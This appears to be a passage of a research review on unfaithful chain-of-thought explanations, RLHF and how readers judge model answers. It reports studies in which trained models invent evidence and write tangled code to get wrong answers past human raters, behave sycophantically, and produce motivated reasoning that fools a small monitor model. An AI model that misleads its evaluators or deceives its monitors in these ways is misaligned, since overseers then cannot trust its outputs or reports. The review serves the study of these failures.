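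A model's early answer can persist even if the model never writes it down. The question stays in the text throughout, and Levy and colleagues explain that the model can recreate its earlier internal activity exactly from the same text. Whatever favoured an answer at the start therefore remains available at every later word.

Settling on an answer before reasoning does little harm when that answer is correct, as it often is. Cox and colleagues point out that re-deriving an answer from scratch is wasteful when the model is already confident, and that returning to a good first answer can be better than following a mistake to its conclusion. On the social questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 90% without reasoning and 89% with it. Its written reasons could be sound even if they had little effect on the answer.

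The early answer is not always final, either. Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with an argument for the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, every model changed more than half of its answers, although the early signal had predicted the original ones almost perfectly. Their name for this signal, "pre-committed answer", therefore suggests more firmness than they found.

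It is unclear how much of this applies to current reasoning models. Cox and colleagues tested one and had some success predicting its answers but little steering them. Young cites two 2026 studies of newer models. One found that the models often settle on an answer early and keep writing, and the other found that the last 15% to 30% of a chain of thought has less influence on the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports many more cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, found by changing the question and checking how the model's behaviour changes. Some of these chains of thought give no false reason but leave out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not predict what the model would do.

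Outsiders cannot run every test on the strongest models, because editing a chain of thought requires access to it and steering requires access to the model's internal activity. Arcuschin and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's thinking models because the company does not publish their reasoning. Most of the evidence also comes from short questions that a model can answer without writing much. A long mathematical proof is different because the model probably has to write out at least some of the work before it can settle the result.

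### Treating the reasoning as an explanation anyway

Many researchers already rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mention chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's reasoning. The share was higher among medical papers (14 of 35) and papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (14 of 37).

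Barez and colleagues do not conclude that chains of thought are useless. A doctor may be able to check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model gives, even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. But if the two cases only looked similar, those reasons would hide why the diagnosis was wrong. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a chain of thought is faithful before using it as an explanation. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing a model's answers to a question and its reverse.

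People also give unfaithful reasons, and we still listen to them, but Barez and colleagues argue that models differ in three ways: people in important roles face cross-examination against documents and other evidence, nobody normally trains people to separate what they say from what they think, and researchers can legitimately inspect a model's internal activity. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because cross-examination seldom helped mock jurors spot a flawed study. The third is stronger, because it gives researchers a way to check models that they do not have for people. Barez and colleagues admit that such inspection does not yet work reliably on large models, and the argument will matter more once it does.

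### Is "rationalisation" the right word?

In everyday use, rationalisation suggests a motive. A person acts for a reason they would rather not admit, perhaps even to themselves, and finds a more respectable one to give. Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "implicit post-hoc rationalization" and compare it to motivated reasoning, because the models adjusted their facts and arguments to suit the answer. But they say they measured only behaviour and have not established what caused it.

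Levy and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They regard a chain of thought as working material that the model uses to continue, not as a report of what it has done, so on their view it cannot be a dishonest report. In a variation on their Catalan-number example, the program adds 10 to each number it writes down, so that 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 become 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtracts 10 whenever it reads them back. A reader would think the numbers were wrong, but the program can still use them correctly. Similarly, a model might write "I need to reconsider this approach" because the phrase helps with the next step, without reconsidering anything.

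The text's ordinary meaning still matters, though the objection is a good warning against reading motives into the text. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that their model relied on the words' meaning rather than a private code. The objection is also weaker for the explanation in a final answer because, as Levy and colleagues note, training shapes that text for people to read.

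"Post-hoc justification" is a safer term because it describes when the reasons arose and implies no motive, but applying it still requires evidence. One of Gemini's answers about the salt flat could not show that the model was already biased towards "No". Researchers saw the bias only when they compared hundreds of answers to the question and its reverse.

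## Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

When raters cannot fully check an answer, an RLHF reward model may learn to give high scores to whatever made answers appealing, such as a confident tone or supporting quotations. A language model that cannot find the right answer can still raise its score by arguing better, so training could make its wrong answers more convincing.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes an unwanted kind of answer more common. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by *e*ᵝʳ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Wrong answers become more common if *e*ᵝʳ is higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Because the function is exponential, a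 few very high scores can outweigh many low ones.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time. Every right answer scores 1. Nine in ten wrong answers are clumsy and score 0, but the tenth is convincing and scores 3.

| Strength of training | Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | Convincing ones, as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 50% | 10% |
| Light (β = 0.5) | 45% | 33% |
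| Heavy (β = 2) | 85% | 98% |

Wrong answers score lower on average than right ones (0.3 versus 1), so light training makes them rarer. But the wrong answers that remain are already more convincing, and heavy training makes the convincing ones dominate. A model that almost never gets a question wrong is much safer, because there are few wrong answers for training to amplify.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for raters who see only part of what a system did. If the behaviour that looks best to them is not actually the best, fully successful training produces a system that leads raters to overestimate its performance, performs worse in order to reassure them, or both. These results describe idealised training, so experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is in practice.

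### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks with known right answers and had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

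The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong-answer acceptance, before and after | Mistaken judgements of any kind, before and after |
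|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, acceptance of wrong answers rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points in reading and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models barely improved at either task. The comparison used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the rise.

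In the reading task, raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and with the first reward model they did worse than a coin toss. Greater leniency alone does not explain this. About half of the model's answers were right, so accepting more answers of both kinds would have left the total number of mistakes almost unchanged. The raters were still trying. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

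Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the original's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also kept to one side of the argument, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

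The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct. The models improved at the tasks, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

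### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study and found what they consider major bugs in its training code. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the passage supported it.

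During training, the model also saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, while the average passage had about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as the judge, the re-examination estimated that almost nine in ten of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. In those cases, the model could only guess and then defend its guess. The truncation was milder in the programming setup, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. That setup also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

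Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The shortened passages were therefore not the whole explanation, and the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. However, the re-examination looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, so it would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same, which is also a form of the problem.

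The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in real products that learned from users' feedback. But they dispute that this experiment shows what standard RLHF does, and expect that the experiment's flaws greatly inflated the effect. They ran no study with human raters, and corrected only the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes.

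The original researchers replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many companies outside the leading laboratories may have to shorten their training texts. They said they never told the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded them for it, but accepted that people could disagree about the line between intended and unintended deception.

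The reply is partly convincing. Raters who could see the whole passage still made mistakes in over 40% of their judgements before RLHF, so three minutes was not enough for reliable checking. But the reply does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. The paper does not discuss this omission and presents the training as standard practice.

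The critics' objections do not undermine the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from these trained models. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce convincing wrong answers when the model cannot reliably identify correct answers and the reward does not reliably favor them, but it does not measure how much ordinary RLHF does this.

### Do raters prefer answers that agree with them?

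A wrong answer could be more appealing if it agrees with the user. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants of the time and looked for its source in human preferences. In 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

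They then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time.

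Crowdworkers also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less often when the misconceptions were harder. They did not necessarily hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so this was closer to a test of persuasion than of flattery. The test was also a hard one, because the researchers had selected each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts.

The effect of training was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses from an earlier model reduced two kinds of sycophancy.

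Newer evidence suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable responses were in three datasets of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had studied, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries.

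Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

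Even a weak preference for agreement can grow in training. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this predicted whether training made a model more sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its pre-RLHF level.

Grading instructions and user profiles can also increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge instead of human raters, grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played these values down. Putting a profile of the user before the question, without any further training, increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average across 14 models.

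### Learning to argue for what was rewarded

Reinforcement learning can also distort a model's reasoning when the reward depends on the answer and not on how convincing the reasoning is. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, each to favour a different kind of answer. One learned to recommend smaller, immediate payoffs over larger, later ones. Others learned to prefer risky options, to prefer safe options, or to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite.

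As training went on, the models increasingly ignored the principles, and their chains of thought increasingly explained the conflict away. In one case, the principles required the model to prioritise the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate payoff, reasoning that the user might not need the larger reward in a year. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours.

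Such reasoning is usually unsound, but it may still be faithful. If the model's bias led it to discount the later payoff, a chain of thought that discounts that payoff is an accurate record of what happened, so a check for faithfulness alone would not catch the problem.

The reasoning misled another copy of Llama 3 8B that served as a monitor. As training went on, there were more cases in which the monitor correctly reported a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning fooled a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of 60 cases, however long the training had lasted. This is reassuring, though Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small monitors to save time and money.

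The conflict was more extreme than a developer would normally create, because every training example rewarded behaviour that the later principles prohibited. In most settings, the prompt also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which makes post-hoc justification more likely. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, and motivated reasoning increased less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment only once and used no human monitors.

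### Training on reasoning written backwards

Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked steps. One solution is to show a model both the question and the answer, have it write reasoning that connects them, and train another model on the result. The second model therefore learns from reasoning written with the answer in view, though it will later have to reason without it. If the supplied answer is wrong, the training data will also include a fluent argument for it.

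*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops three measures of how much the known answer shapes the reasoning. The table shows how two remedies changed each measure, compared with only asking for reasoning. Lower values are better.

| Measure | What it detects | Strongly told not to reveal the answer | Outline first |
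|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical anchoring | Distinctive words from the answer that appear in the reasoning | −3.3% | −27.6% |
| Trajectory anchoring | How much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about each next piece of text | +10.9% | −29.8% |
| Probabilistic anchoring | How much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning | −5.5% | −21.9% |

Telling the model not to reveal the answer made the text look slightly less dependent on the answer but increased the answer's influence on each step. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, since the model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. The measurements fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

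Their alternative is to write an outline first. Each step has a label, such as "plan" or "evaluate", and a description without results, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline. It can still see the answer, but it also has the outline to follow.

Training on backward reasoning made Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, much worse at unfamiliar problems. Its score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Telling the writer to hide the answer barely helped, with scores of 33.3% to 35.0%. The outline method raised the score to 40.0%, and to 44.2% when the researchers first trained the writer to use outlines properly.

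Backward reasoning may not have caused the whole loss. The training questions came from general chat and contained little competition mathematics, so training on ordinary reasoning about the same questions might also have lowered the score. The researchers did compare the two on a test of open-ended questions, where ordinary reasoning scored 45.2, basic backward reasoning 44.0, and the best outline method 55.1.

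### How strong is the case for each route?

There is a strong case that human approval *can* reward convincing mistakes, because this requires only that raters cannot check everything and that the model sometimes cannot find the right answer. The size of the effect in current RLHF is unknown. A convincing test would repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues with full passages and human raters. There is more direct evidence that raters favor agreement, but the preference is usually small and varies with the raters and the question.

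Howe and Carroll provide good evidence that rewarding answers can distort a small model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that the distorted reasoning would deceive a capable overseer. There is least evidence that backward reasoning causes convincing mistakes. Peng and colleagues show that it can teach models to reason badly, but they did not test whether people find the resulting wrong answers harder to reject.

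## Can readers tell when a model's explanation supports a wrong answer?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could consult the passage or run the program, but readers often have only an answer and an explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people in this position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the vocabulary, but the researchers expected that few could solve the problems.

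Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full chain of thought
- the answer with another model's summary of that chain of thought
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, written by a model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct
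- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

The one-sided explanations were post-hoc justifications by design, since the model started with the answer and then wrote an explanation for it. The table shows the published figures and adds discrimination, which is the gap between the two acceptance rates.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accepted answers that were wrong |
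|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

The share of wrong answers that readers accepted, *w*, can also be calculated from their accuracy, *a*, and the share of right answers they accepted, *r*. Half the answers were right, so *a* is the average of *r* and 1 − *w*, the share of wrong answers rejected, which gives *w* = 1 + *r* − 2*a*. The paper gives slightly different values of *r* elsewhere, such as 76.0% for the chain of thought, where accuracy was 60.4%. With those values, readers accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 55% with the chain of thought, 58% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with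 the two-sided one.

### Do these figures support the paper's conclusions?

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw a model's chain of thought accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than readers who saw the answer alone, but almost the same share of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers of two-sided explanations did, and accuracy was 60.4% in both groups. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. The results for one-sided explanations fit that conclusion better, because readers also accepted more wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for right ones.

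The paper also says that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But this share was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues suggest that these readers knew too little to judge an answer by itself, which is probably true, since accepting answers at random would give a share of 50%. The lower shares in the other groups mean that every kind of explanation gave readers some useful information.

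All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the main statistical analysis compared the other groups only with the two-sided group. In that analysis, the only significant difference for wrong answers was that people accepted more of them with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (*p* = 0.017). Reliably detecting a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% would take about 730 judgements of wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people per group instead of 25.

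The evidence that two-sided explanations improve accuracy is also weak. In the main analysis, readers were more accurate with these explanations than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same paper puts the difference between −2.6 and +17.0 points, a range that includes zero.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, provides clearer evidence of harm. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, adding written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance on it, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With written reasoning, the over-reliance rate was 75% among tutors and 80% among online participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

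### What an argument against the answer adds

Readers of two-sided explanations accepted both right and wrong answers about 7 points less often than readers of chains of thought. They were more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much like the mock jurors who heard an opposing expert. This caution is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

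One problem asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The model's answer, π²/4 − 2, was correct. The case against it listed possible mistakes. One was getting −1 instead of 1 for a smaller integral along the way, which would indeed give π²/4 + 2, another of the options, but the model had not made this mistake. Readers who can do the smaller integral learn where to check, while others learn only that the calculation could have gone wrong, which is true of any calculation.

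The results partly fit this explanation. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 64.0% with a two-sided explanation and 47.4% with the answer alone. Those who said they could not solve it did about equally well with a two-sided explanation (56.7%) and a chain of thought (58.9%). Those who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate with the answer alone (80.0%, compared with 61.5% with a two-sided explanation). These subgroups are even smaller than the main groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

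### Questions that readers can already answer

Explanations could matter less when people know the subject. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested this with 100 common-sense questions. People rated how plausible one right and one wrong answer to each question were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer. The researchers chose this model because people in a small pilot study most often preferred its arguments.

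One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the right answer, "bedroom", was that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms, so privacy is hard to ensure.

The researchers collected 3,000 new ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The table averages the two question sets.

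| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible but made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is really obvious. Opposing arguments had the largest effect, lowering the plausibility ratings of right answers by more than a point. Longer arguments did not have noticeably larger effects than shorter ones.

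On the common-sense questions, every kind of argument, including arguments on both sides, made readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the exam problems, readers did better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. One reason may be that the model's answers to the exam problems alone gave readers almost no information, so even a flawed explanation could help, whereas people judging common-sense questions already had good evidence from their own experience, and an argument could distract them from it.

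The earlier ratings came from a separate study, so its raters may have used the scale differently. This could explain part of the narrowing, but not the difference between supporting and opposing arguments, because the researchers measured both in one study. The ratings also do not show how many people would have accepted a wrong answer, since the average rose from 2.38 to 2.84 but stayed below 3, or "plausible".

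### Which errors do readers notice?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements to find out what readers overlook. Each of their 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

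The researchers started with explanations that a model and two people had checked. They left some unchanged and put one of three errors into the others:

- an omission, which removed an important step
- a contradiction, which reversed a claim so that it conflicted with another step
- a hallucination, which added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description

They also showed each situation with two verdicts, one that matched the original dataset's label and one that did not. The table shows how often people said there was an error.

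| Planted error | All verdicts | Matching verdict | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People missed about six in ten omissions but only about a third of the other errors. A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but to notice an omission, the reader has to work out what is missing. Readers may also supply the missing step without asking whether it is true. Some participants may have noticed the gap but thought the step was too obvious to mention, as it sometimes is in a good explanation.

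Omissions were also the hardest errors for six tested models to detect. Asking the models specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but they then also reported errors in half of the error-free explanations. Omissions matter in practice because they were the most common error in the models' own explanations.

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict was the opposite of the dataset's, but they also reported far more errors in clean explanations. Compared with those false alarms, they reported contradictions 51 points more often when the verdict matched and 55 points more often when it was the opposite. For omissions, the differences were 27 and 21 points. Disagreeing with a verdict thus seems to make people more suspicious without making them much better at finding errors.

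However, the suspicion could be reasonable. An argument for a wrong verdict may contain an error even if the researchers did not plant one. The labels also reflect only the judgments of the dataset's annotators, and people can reasonably disagree about moral questions.

### Agreement, tone and trust

Trust and agreement had a correlation of 0.82 in this experiment, but people rated the two one after the other and may have given both similar ratings. The researchers got better evidence that agreement creates trust by changing the verdict themselves. With clean explanations, average trust fell from 4.45 out of 7 for matching verdicts to 1.97 for opposite ones. Planting a contradiction in an explanation with a matching verdict lowered trust much less, to 3.10.

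Participants trusted a flawed explanation less when they noticed the error. Those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it, which is close to the 3.23 average for clean explanations. When the error was an omission, 27.5% of participants missed it and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

Park and colleagues also varied the explanations' tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of cautious explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. The difference was largest for omissions. These averages apparently include explanations without errors, because the average for flawed ones alone would be about 58%. People reading confident explanations may therefore have raised fewer false alarms as well as missed more real errors.

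### Explanations that feel helpful

Readers are poor judges of which explanations help them. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants said a chain of thought had helped, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. But participants answered this question after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

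*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared standard chains of thought with longer explanations redesigned for readers. The 80 participants each judged whether four answers to school mathematics problems were correct. They rated the redesigned explanations as more useful, but judged 62% of answers correctly with them and 68% with the standard ones. This difference was not statistically significant. Average trust was about 6 out of 7 in both groups, even though half of the answers were wrong.

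Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six explanation formats with 50 people, using fairly short problems. The most popular format gave a plan and then carried it out. With this format, people found the step containing a planted error 57.1% of the time and reported an error in 19.2% of correct explanations. With ordinary step-by-step text, the figures were 95.5% and 7.7%.

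Each person saw each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the false-alarm rates probably represent about five false alarms versus two. The difference in finding errors is larger and more convincing, though it may depend on where the researchers put the errors. The experiment also shows that people can be very good at finding mistakes when a problem is easy and they know to look for one. Park and colleagues asked about errors too, but their participants judged moral arguments, where it is harder to say what counts as a mistake.

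In all of these experiments, the researchers chose or created the errors, often making wrong answers as common as correct ones. The results can show which explanations help more, but not how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use. A person who uses the same system for weeks might also learn from its mistakes, which these participants had little chance to do.

### Can readers tell which steps influenced the model?

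A reader who judges an answer correctly may still misunderstand how the model reached it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of its chains of thought. But a different model had written those explanations after seeing the answer, so they could not have helped produce it.

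One reason may be that chains of thought are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning an average comprehensibility score of 3.46. Summaries of it scored 4.55 and explanations written afterwards scored 4.27, but readers easily mistake a clear explanation for an accurate one.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see how one step in a chain of thought influences another. They used 15 school mathematics problems and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They measured influence as follows:

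1. Choose a target sentence in the model's chain of thought.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again, with its random variation switched off.
4. Have another model score how similar the new sentence is in meaning to the original, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less means that the deleted sentence influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more means that it did not. The researchers set aside unclear cases.

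Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. Participants had to pick that sentence, with a hint showing how the target would begin without it. The 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions each. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%.

People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. Agreement between participants was not much of a sign that they were right either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time.

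One example shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks how far he runs in total. For the target sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," the correct choice is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model starts a different sentence, about what it should find first. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions the 60 metres.

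Deleting the sentence about the 60 metres has no effect because the model can still read the distance in the original problem. The model may still have used that sentence when it was there, just as a model may calculate √144 even though it could recall the answer, so a reader who chose that sentence had a sensible reason. The test shows that people cannot predict what happens when a sentence is deleted, but it does not show that they misunderstand where the model got its facts.

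People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. The study had 80 people but only 50 questions, so this gap could reflect either a general difference between the models or the particular sentences the researchers selected.

Levy and colleagues' experiment did not include reasoning written by people, so it cannot establish their conclusion that reasoning models use language very differently from people. Readers might find it just as hard to tell which sentence in a person's notes led to the next. The result is still a good reason to be careful with chains of thought, because educated readers could hardly tell which sentences had changed what the model wrote next, even on problems they could easily solve themselves.

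## Are people misled more easily by a model than by a person?

Readers in those experiments often accepted models' wrong answers, but they might have accepted a person's wrong answers just as readily. In an early comparison, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked its replies against accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of them.

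They then showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the forum. The programmers had 20 minutes to judge as many pairs as possible, and they could search the web and run the code. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed the model's logical and thorough explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting an error.

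The programmers still rated the human answers as more correct (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for ChatGPT) and preferred them 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. That rate is high partly because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions in the test (63%). The study does not report how often the programmers missed errors in human answers, so it cannot show which source misled them more.

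In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people without medical expertise rated answers from doctors and from a model. Physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. The participants found the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, but this comparison has the same gap, since it included no matching set of inaccurate answers from doctors.

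The 52% error rate is out of date. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and by August 2026 OpenAI's models were proving new results in mathematics. But later models shared GPT-3.5's weakness on newer questions. GPT-3.5 made errors on 47% of the questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% of those posted afterwards, probably because its training data contained less about the newer topics. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Their average scores on questions about software projects were about 17% and 14% lower for questions posted after their training data ended.

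### When both argue for the wrong answer

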